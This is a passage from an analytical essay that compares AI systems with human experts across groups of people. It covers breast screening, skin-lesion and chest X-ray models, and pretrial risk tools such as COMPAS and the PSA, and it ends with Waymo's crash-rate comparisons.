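British researchers have filled part of this gap by simulating what would have happened if AI had taken over part of the second reader's job on 306,839 old mammograms from three screening centres (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*). The AI's opinion counted as the second reading if it agreed with the first reader's; otherwise, a second human read the mammogram as usual. Several of the researchers worked for the companies behind the AI.

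One London centre had recorded ethnicity. There, cancers found per 1,000 screenings fell from 9.9 to 9.6 among White women and from 8.0 to 7.9 among all other women. Both results passed the study's non-inferiority test, which allowed a loss of up to 5%, or about 0.5 cancers per 1,000 for White women. So neither group lost much, but the test doesn't rule out small losses. The difference between the groups narrowed slightly, but only because White women lost more. The simulation was also better at revealing losses than gains, since nobody had followed up the women whom only the AI would have recalled.

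Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's AI system with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Many of the researchers work for Google. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first reader caught 43.7%. These rates look low because the researchers counted any cancer that appeared within 39 months, including cancers that may have been invisible at the time of screening. The AI also wrongly flagged more healthy women, 5.7% compared with 4.8%.

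The team found no notable differences between the AI and the reader by age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation or breast density, but the AI failed the non-inferiority test in two groups. In the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, its sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but there were so few cancers that it could really have been ten points lower. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer out of the 21 in that group.

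Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair test needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Oberije and colleagues had 19,273 screenings of Black women, which would include about 154 cancers at a rate of eight per 1,000. That is probably just enough to report results for Black women separately, but the main comparison grouped them with Asian women and women of mixed or other ethnicity.

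*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, another study from March 2026, followed the process through to arbitration. It found no notable differences by subgroup among 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. One of the larger shortfalls was among women of unspecified ethnicity, who had 83 cancers. The AI arm caught a net of about five fewer of these, a difference of six percentage points, and the margin of error just included zero. If that loss is real, it would be hard to fix, because nobody knows what these women have in common. Kelly and colleagues left out healthy women who never returned for another screening, and acknowledge that this may have removed some who were too poor to attend regularly.

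The clearest failure in their study depended on the scanning equipment. Google's system recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one manufacturer's older machines and 10.9% of those scanned on its newer ones. When the team ran the system at two London services without affecting anyone's care, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with the first readers' 3.8% and 5.3%. Changing the cut-off after about two weeks lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Had the system been making decisions, many healthy women at those clinics, whatever their ethnicity, would have been recalled when a human reader would not have recalled them.

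### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger difference between groups. The researchers collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result, and matched lesions on the lightest and darkest skin by diagnosis and by the patient's age and sex. Three AI models and three dermatologists judged which lesions were cancerous. The table shows the share of cancers caught by the dermatologists and two of the models. It omits the third model, which missed most cancers on every skin tone.

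| | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 72% | 59% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% |
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% |

DeepDerm was three points behind the dermatologists on light skin and 36 points behind on dark skin. Its AUC on dark skin was 0.50, which is no better than chance, so a different cut-off would not have helped. Replacing dermatologists with either model would have left dark-skinned patients much worse off.

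However, neither model beat the dermatologists on light skin either, so someone who counted only total harm would also have rejected both models. The study therefore isn't an example of the conflict in the first worked case, where a system helps most people and hurts the rest.

The failure was also fixable. Daneshjou and colleagues first tried training methods meant to make DeepDerm fairer using its existing data, but the gap didn't shrink. They then trained it further on the new photographs, and its AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin. It also identified cancer on dark skin better than the dermatologists did. These results come from a single collection of photographs, so they show that the gap was avoidable, but not how well the retrained model would do in another clinic.

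The dermatologists' results also need careful interpretation. The dermatologists saw only a photograph, without a medical history or a chance to examine the patient, and Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about dermatologists in general. The photographs also include only lesions that somebody had thought worth a biopsy. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, the test leaves out the ones they never biopsied, which makes doctors look better than they are.

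### When doctors use the AI

Groh and colleagues tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries, who had an AI's advice, on 364 photographs spread almost evenly over the six standard skin types. The primary care doctors were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and the AI's suggestions widened that gap by five points.

If about a third of the photographs showed the two darkest skin types, generalists' average gain of nine points means they gained roughly 11 points on lighter skin and six on darker skin. The system would therefore be allowed under a rule against making any group worse off, but the wider gap between skin tones would count against it under a rule requiring equal performance.

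Dermatologists' accuracy also rose by nine points, from 27% to 36%, and Groh and colleagues found that their accuracy gap between light and dark skin did not widen significantly. They suggest that generalists make poorer use of the AI's advice because they know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Generalists who saw mostly white patients were already seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Grote and Keeling cite research in which novices tended to rely too heavily on algorithms while experts kept to their own diagnoses.

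Screen layout affected doctors' accuracy more than patients' skin tone did. Groh and colleagues gave doctors three buttons, which let them replace their leading diagnosis with the AI's suggestion, add the suggestion to their list or ignore it. Putting the "replace" button at the bottom instead of the top lowered the accuracy of dermatologists using AI by 12 points and of generalists by seven. A hospital that tests only the model would miss this effect. The experiment differed greatly from ordinary practice, since doctors worked from one image and learned the right answer after each case.

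### Newer skin models

Most later studies have tested models but not doctors. A meta-analysis from December 2025, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that AUC was on average 0.07 lower on darker skin. In tests reported in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), two general medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on the darkest skin type, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. These scores are low, but doctors find such photographs hard too. The dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' experiment named the right disease first only 27% of the time, though they saw different images and had no list of answers to choose from. Because no doctors took the same test as the models, the 28.1% score doesn't show whether patients would be worse off with the model than with a doctor.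 The same question is open for DermAssist, an app that reached the public, because Google has not reported how it performs in use.

Unfamiliar diseases may be a bigger problem than skin tone. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four models on darker skin with similar diseases, and on unfamiliar diseases across many skin tones. A model trained on skin cancer scored 0.62 on familiar conditions, where 1 is perfect, and 0.21 on a collection dominated by conditions such as eczema and infections. Across the four models, scores differed between skin tones by 0.10 to 0.18, and not always in the same direction. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

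The scores aren't strictly comparable because the tests had different numbers of possible answers, and each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. But the researchers also tested whether the cancer model grouped photographs of the same unfamiliar condition together, which doesn't require naming the condition, and it did barely better than chance. In a clinic where most patients have eczema or scabies, the people the model fails could have any skin tone, and collecting more photographs of cancer on dark skin would not have helped them.

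### Chest X-rays

Much of the concern about AI that reads chest X-rays comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021). The models it tested were more likely to classify a sick patient as healthy if the patient was female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. The study did not compare the models with radiologists, so it showed a gap in performance between groups but not whether these patients would have fared better with doctors.

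Later work has traced much of the gap to the cut-off at which a model reports disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in each racial group, yet made different errors across groups when the same cut-off applied to everyone. This can happen if sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores. A single cut-off then misses more of them but also gives that group fewer false alarms.

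A hospital could respond by lowering the cut-off for the group whose disease the model misses, accepting more false alarms. Each new hospital that uses the model may have to adjust the cut-off again. The same paper cites a study in which models that researchers had corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data.

The gaps between groups of patients can be sizeable. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describes a test by Glocker and colleagues that scored models by their sensitivity minus false-alarm rate. The score for detecting fluid around the lungs was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups, and the score for identifying X-rays that showed nothing wrong was about 7% lower for women.

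Yang and colleagues made the fullest comparison with radiologists. They tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their accompanying reports without disease labels, against three radiologists on the same 666 X-rays. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists overall, but how often it missed disease varied more between groups, especially between white men and Black women. Averaging the radiologists' results may have hidden differences among them, and 666 X-rays include few sick patients from a group as specific as Black women.

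A Black woman can't judge from these gaps whether to prefer the radiologist. She would need the model's and the radiologists' miss rates for Black women, measured on enough patients.

Yang and colleagues found even larger gaps in a Spanish collection, though it had no radiologist readings for comparison. Miss rates differed by more than 20 percentage points between adults under 40 and those over 80 for 45 of 48 findings, and by more than five points between men and women for 31. Newer methods didn't reliably narrow these gaps. CheXzero had smaller gaps than an older type of model on X-rays from the hospital where it was trained, but generally larger ones on X-rays from elsewhere.

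### When accuracy gives the wrong answer

Even a study with doctors in every group can mislead if it counts all errors equally. Yang and colleagues found that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, so deciding whether a group is worse off means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The subgroup net benefit formula from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues does this. Without its terms for a group's starting health and the strength of the treatment, it reduces to

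net benefit = TP − FP × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP again count correct and needless referrals. If the threshold t is 10%, nine needless referrals cancel one correct one.

Suppose doctors and an AI system each assess 1,000 people in group A, of whom 50 are ill, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Ill people referred | Healthy people referred | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
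| Group A, doctors | 30 | 45 | 93.5% | 25 |
| Group A, AI | 35 | 36 | 94.9% | 31 |
| Group B, doctors | 60 | 45 | 91.5% | 55 |
| Group B, AI | 80 | 135 | 84.5% | 65 |

Both groups gain from the system when it is judged by net benefit, and B gains more, although it looks like a clear case of absolute group harm when judged by accuracy. Accuracy rises slightly for A and falls seven points for B, so the gap between them grows from two points to more than ten. But the system also finds 20 more ill people in B, and the 90 needless referrals it adds offset the benefit of finding only ten of them.

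Whether B is worse off with the system depends on t. If the follow-up test is risky enough that a referral is worthwhile only when the risk of illness is above 20%, four needless referrals cancel out one correct one. B's net benefit is then about 49 with doctors and 46 with the system. B is worse off with the system whenever t is above about 18%. Accuracy can also make a system look better than it is. If a system referred 50 ill people and nine healthy people in B, its accuracy would be 94.1%, higher than the doctors', but its net benefit at a t of 10% would be 49, compared with 55 for the doctors, because it would miss ten more ill people.

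The same arithmetic applies to Google's mammography system. Per 1,000 women, it flagged about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and recalled roughly eight more healthy women. It therefore has a higher net benefit for anyone who would accept five needless recalls to find one more cancer, provided that further tests would have found the cancers it flagged early. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues want developers to routinely report net benefit for each group. Developers would also have to calculate it for doctors to show whether patients are worse off with the AI.

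### Who is worse off

The table sorts the main findings by whether researchers measured people on the same group.

| Patients | Human comparison for that group | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with extremely dense breasts (Gommers and colleagues) | Two radiologists, in a randomised trial | Gained more than women overall |
| Black, Asian and mixed or other ethnicity women in London, combined (Oberije and colleagues) | Two readers, in a simulation | No large loss |
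| Women of mixed ethnicity (Kelly and colleagues) | First reader, same mammograms | Too few cancers to tell |
| Dark-skinned patients, if older models replaced dermatologists (Daneshjou and colleagues) | Three dermatologists, same photographs | Worse off |
| Dark-skinned patients of generalists using AI (Groh and colleagues) | The same doctors without AI | Gained, but less than others |
| Black women having chest X-rays (Yang and colleagues) | Radiologists' gap between groups | Wider gap, harm unknown |
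| Dark-skinned patients and newer models (*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities*) | None | Unknown |

None of these studies shows the case at the centre of the dispute, a medical system that beats doctors overall but leaves an identifiable group worse off than before. The one clear loss involves models that were worse than dermatologists for nearly everyone. The lack of examples is only weak reassurance, because most of the studies were too small to detect such a case or weren't designed to. CheXzero could be one, and so could many products that nobody has compared with doctors for each group of patients.

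The comparison also assumes that the patient could see a doctor. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an estimate that three billion people lack adequate care for skin disease. For someone with no access to a dermatologist, a model that catches 23% of cancers might be better than nothing, or it might be worse if a false all-clear stops them from travelling to a clinic. None of the studies here measured how such patients fare without the model.

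### A trial that could answer the question

A larger version of the MASAI trial would be an expensive way to find out whether AI makes screening less sensitive for a particular ethnic group. MASAI's results imply about 420 cancers among the women screened with AI and 355 among the others. An ethnic group that made up a tenth of the participants would have had about 40 cancers in each arm, and the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity between the arms would have been about plus or minus 19 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 150,000 women from that group.

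Kelly and colleagues' estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 examinations is far smaller because the AI and the human reader judge the same mammograms, so differences between the women don't blur the comparison. To use this advantage, a practical trial would have two separate teams assess every patient, one working as usual and one with the AI, without seeing each other's conclusions. The hospital would follow up anyone flagged by either team, so no patient would lose a referral they would have received in ordinary care. It would also track the patients whom both teams cleared, to learn which diseases both had missed.

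Before starting, the researchers would name the groups, the largest loss they would tolerate in each, and how many needless referrals they would accept to find one more case. They would then recruit until every group had enough ill patients. For skin disease, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, recommends measuring skin tone directly instead of inferring it from race, and including enough of the rarer cancers. Researchers should also record the scanner, the clinic and the doctor's level of training, because some of the largest differences so far have been associated with these.

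Because every flagged patient gets follow-up, this design compares what the two teams find but can't show what happens to patients when one team misses something. That takes a randomised trial like MASAI, with ethnicity recorded and all groups included, to check whether interval cancers or deaths rise. Hospitals would then have to keep checking after launch, because scanners and patients change. No single hospital could do this alone, since even two months of data from two services in Kelly and colleagues' silent test contained too few cancers to judge fairness.

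## Pretrial risk tools: who gains from better predictions?

When a judge jails someone before trial, the court never learns how that person would have behaved if released. This makes it hard to tell whether a risk tool predicts better than judges do, and for whom. A hospital testing an AI system, by contrast, can follow up every patient whom either team flags.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The judge may also set cash bail, and people who can't pay it stay in jail even though no court has found them guilty. The judge mainly considers whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released. Wrongly releasing or detaining someone is a serious mistake. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*,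 cite research showing that detention makes a conviction more likely, lengthens sentences and makes it harder to find work.

A pretrial risk tool estimates the chance of misconduct from recorded facts. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judges' decisions, reports that most such tools are simple statistical formulas. It cites an earlier review of six pretrial tools, which found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 (0.5 is chance). The tools therefore predict better than chance but make many errors.

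### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge has 100 defendants with the same age, charge and record. She releases the 70 who have family in the courtroom and jails the other 30. If seven of the 70 miss their trial, a researcher can't assume that 10% of the jailed defendants would have done so too, because the family support that persuaded the judge may also have made the 70 more likely to appear. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

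One solution uses differences between judges. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases by chance. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 900 and have a model pick the 100 riskiest to jail instead. Because the judge released those 100, the researcher knows whether they missed court. If 45 of them did, the remaining 800 include 90 who missed court, compared with 112 of the 800 the strict judge released.

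*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. About 758,000 of these cases went to a judge for a release decision. The paper simulated replacing the judges with a model that chose whom to jail, which the city didn't do. In the simulations, the model cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

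Who gains depends on how a court uses the better predictions. If it jails as many defendants as before, the public gets all the benefit through lower crime. If it keeps crime constant, defendants benefit because fewer of them are jailed.

The gains can also be uneven by race. With the jail population held constant, the unconstrained model cut crime by a quarter but raised the Black share of people jailed from about 57% to 60%, so roughly 4% more Black defendants would have gone to jail. Measured by jailing, Black defendants as a group would have been worse off even though the average outcome improved. Preventing this would have sacrificed very little of the reduction in crime. When Kleinberg and colleagues made the model keep each racial group's share of the jail population where judges had put it, crime still fell by almost as much. When they made it release every group at the same rate,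 crime fell by about 23%.

The model did better than judges partly because judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tests whether any information missing from the data, combined with a preference such as leniency towards the young, could justify a judge's choices. For at least 20% of the 25 busiest judges, no such combination could under the paper's assumptions, and those judges reacted too little to differences in risk.

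Replacing only these judges with a model gave results at least as good as the status quo under a range of views about the cost of detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that replacing every judge gave less clear results, which depended on how bad one thinks detention is. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so the findings may not describe its courts today. (The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which published the report, received support to build a release tool for the city, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge.)

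Comparisons with people other than judges are less informative. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when nobody told the participants after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, but they know things about a defendant that a written summary leaves out.

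### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these tools concerns COMPAS, a commercial product used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts that COMPAS made about the same percentage of errors for Black and white defendants. But among people police did not rearrest, ProPublica found that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

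Both descriptions can be true of one tool, as with the medical test that wrongly flagged more healthy people in the group with more illness. A formula gives the size of the gap. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will be rearrested. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of those people the tool fails to flag, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to be rearrested, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. All the wrong flags fall on the (1 − p)N people who will not be rearrested. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of those people gives

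false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's flags are all correct or all wrong. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 300 |
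| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To lower the first group's rate to 17% with the same PPV, the tool would have to flag only 26% of the people in that group who will be rearrested, instead of 60%. If it still flagged 60% of them, its flags in that group would have to be right 78% of the time. That would take a better predictor, and a flag would then indicate a higher chance of rearrest in the first group than in the second.

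Suppose a court jails everyone the tool flags. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has a 40% chance of going to jail if he is in the first group, compared with 17% if he is in the second. Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but that does not help the defendants who are wrongly jailed.

The 23-point difference is a performance gap, though, and doesn't by itself show absolute group harm. ProPublica's comparison included no figures for judges, so it couldn't show whether COMPAS left Black defendants worse off.

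The formula doesn't make every gap unavoidable, either. Jabri (2019), also using Broward County data, found that adding information about defendants' neighbourhoods barely improved predictions but substantially widened the differences in false positive rates by race and economic status. A developer could leave that information out with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Arrests are not crimes

So far p has been the share of people whom police rearrest, but courts care about whether people commit crimes. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups will commit a crime, and police arrest 60% of offenders in the first group and 40% in the second. The records will then include 180 offenders from the first group and 120 from the second. A tool trained on these records will tend to rate the first group as riskier, and a check against later arrests will appear to confirm it. The health software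 that predicted spending instead of sickness had a similar fault.

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite a study in which errors in 4% to 7% of arrest data produced a statistically significant bias against Black defendants in COMPAS. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that critics of a planned sentencing tool in Pennsylvania argued that racial profiling distorts arrests, and that the state switched to predicting reconviction. Reconviction still depends on an arrest, so the switch can remove only part of the distortion.

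Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because courts record these themselves and the records depend less on where police patrol. This makes the New York simulations more credible than studies based on arrests. But missing a court date is not equivalent to committing a crime, and sending a reminder might be better than jailing someone who is likely to miss court.

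### What Kentucky's judges did with the advice

Even an unbiased prediction helps a group only through the decisions people make with it. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges were already receiving these risk levels, and the predictions did not change, so researchers had an unusual chance to study how judges made decisions with the same predictions but new advice.

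Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which came with a new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The recommendation raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so Albright suggests that the recommendation influenced them because they could share the blame with the legislature that had designed it if a released defendant committed a crime.

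Black defendants gained less from the advice than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. This can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge has 900 white and 100 Black low-risk defendants, and another has 500 of each. After the advice arrives, the first judge spares an extra 20% of each group from money bail, and the second spares an extra 5%. The share spared rises by about 15 percentage points among white defendants and 7.5 among Black defendants.

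Both groups gained but the gap between them widened, as it did when AI advice helped generalist doctors less on dark skin than on light skin. Changing the risk score would not have closed the gap, because the score was the same for both groups, so the state would have had to persuade the reluctant judges.

Avoiding money bail also doesn't always change whether a defendant is released, since some people could have paid and others are held for different reasons. According to Pruss's summary of earlier research, Kentucky's tool did not increase releases overall. Defendants may therefore have benefited less than the change in bail decisions suggests.

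### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a modern pretrial tool in a working court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated PSA scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first 12 months. The table uses its counts to show how often the judge required cash bail.

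| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |
| Non-white women | 17 of 81 (21%) | 6 of 73 (8%) |
| White women | 24 of 115 (21%) | 27 of 131 (21%) |
| Everyone | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' behaviour, and no substantial effect on racial differences. They found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. The biggest change in the table is for non-white women, but it is based on 23 cash-bail decisions.

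The trial was too small to measure the tool's effect on racial disparities precisely. The gap in cash bail between non-white and white men shrank by about one percentage point with the PSA, but the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so the tool could have noticeably widened or narrowed the gap.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to ask whether the PSA made judges more accurate. Random assignment lets them get round the selective labels problem. Let D be the number of people who receive cash bail, M the number released without it who then miss court, and R the unknown number who would miss court if everyone were released without cash bail. The judge wrongly releases M people. Of the D people given bail, R − M would have missed court, so the judge gave bail needlessly to the other D − (R − M). Adding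 the two kinds of error gives

errors = D − R + 2M

R is unknown, but because cases were randomly assigned, it is about the same proportion of cases with and without the PSA. Subtracting one error rate from the other therefore cancels it out. Without the PSA, 218 of the people released without cash bail missed court, and with it 221 did. The error rate for missed court dates was therefore about 0.8 percentage points higher with the PSA. By the same calculation, the error rate for new crimes was about 1.7 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement.

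The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% of cases where the judge did. When they disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. In the cases without a printout, following the PSA automatically would have meant cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, rather than the actual 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed court dates and violent crime, and tended to produce more unnecessary cash bail. A large language model in their 2024 analysis also did worse than the judge.

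This is consistent with the New York simulations, which used a more complex model and different judges. But it means nobody can assume a tool beats the judges in one court just because another tool beat other judges elsewhere. In Dane County, a defender of the total-harm position would have no reason to let the PSA decide alone.

### When judges overrule the tool

Judges who overrule a tool may be using information it lacks, or they may be adding mistakes of their own. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial tool. They compared each judge's results with those the tool would have achieved at the same release rate, so a judge didn't look worse merely for being more lenient.

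Overriding the tool made 90% of judges less accurate, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release against its advice. The other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness, but they were only about six people, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

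The two groups of judges had similar politics and experience, although the more accurate ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the tool's own inputs in similar ways but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

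Requiring every judge to follow the tool would prevent many bad overrides, but also some good ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are useful and finding ways to constrain the least skilled judges. A court would need many cases per judge to identify the least skilled, so a policy of trusting only some judges to override the tool could be slow to introduce.

Similar patterns appear at sentencing. Pruss reports that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but were lenient towards young people, sparing many of them the longer sentences the tool would have produced. In Pennsylvania, Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored their new tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing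 decisions. They cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small falls in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Judges as the right comparison

Defenders of risk tools reply that critics hold software to a standard judges don't meet. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimated that two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* looked at defendants whom judges in Miami and Philadelphia had narrowly decided to release. Among them, white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than Black defendants. These borderline defendants should be equally risky whatever their race if judges hold everyone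 to the same standard, so the gap suggests that judges required Black defendants to pose less risk before releasing them.

Defenders are right to compare risk tools with judges, and the comparison can matter a lot. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues, who examined 1,990 cases in Prince William County, Virginia, warn that risk tools may entrench racial inequality, but in their data the tool recommended detention far less often than judges ordered it.

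| | Tool recommended detention | Judges ordered detention |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 19.1% | 59.5% |
| White defendants | 7.0% | 45.0% |

If judges had followed the tool, about two-thirds fewer Black defendants would have gone to jail. The racial gap in detention rates would have narrowed from 14.5 to 12.1 percentage points, but Black defendants would have gone from 1.3 to 2.7 times as likely as white defendants to be detained. Measured by that ratio, the disparity would have become much worse. A Black defendant would still have good reason to choose the tool over the judges, because it would have made detention less likely.

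The number of mistaken detentions is harder to estimate. Hochstedler Webb and colleagues estimate that, among defendants who would not have missed court or reoffended, judges detained 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.7% of white defendants. But the data did not record what defendants did after release, so the estimates come entirely from a statistical model of how the tool and the judges make errors. They are weaker evidence than the New York studies, which had data on what released defendants did.

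Even where judges are biased, a tool may be just as biased or more so. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that a pretrial algorithm can discriminate when its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who are equally likely to misbehave. They built versions for New York that removed this discrimination. One advantage of software is that a developer can test such a correction on past cases before it affects any defendant. But defendants benefit only if judges apply the corrected tool evenly, and judges in Kentucky applied theirs unevenly.

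### Evidence that would settle it

Courts need to compare judges who have the tool with similar judges who don't, and to measure the results separately for each group. A larger version of the Dane County trial could provide this comparison. To measure a change in the racial gap in cash bail among men to within three percentage points, it would need roughly 13,000 men, about nine times as many as in the interim data. It should cover many counties, because Kentucky's racial gap arose mostly from differences between judges, which a trial in one courthouse could miss.

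Researchers would need to count days in jail as well as bail decisions, and count missed court dates separately from arrests. They would also have to decide beforehand how many days of needless detention are as bad as one missed date or one violent crime. Without that decision, the two sides would disagree about whether a tool that jailed fewer Black defendants but led to slightly more missed dates had succeeded.

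The trial could also vary how courts use the advice. Some judges might see only the risk score, others a recommendation, and others a recommendation they could reject only by giving a written reason. If the groups' results depended more on which version judges used than on whether they had the tool at all, courts should improve how judges use the advice before paying for a more accurate predictor.

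## Driverless cars: what crash statistics show about who is hurt

Crashes are easier to study than bail decisions because the outcome is visible whether a person or a computer was driving. Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless taxis alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than the estimate for human drivers, and 95% fewer causing death or serious injury.

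These reductions make a strong case for driverless cars if only total harm counts. The other positions also depend on who is hurt in the remaining crashes, and all of them need a reliable estimate of the crash rate for human drivers.

### Where the human figure comes from

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

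Police never hear about some crashes, while a Waymo car's sensors detect even slight contact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, so the 95% figure is more cautious.

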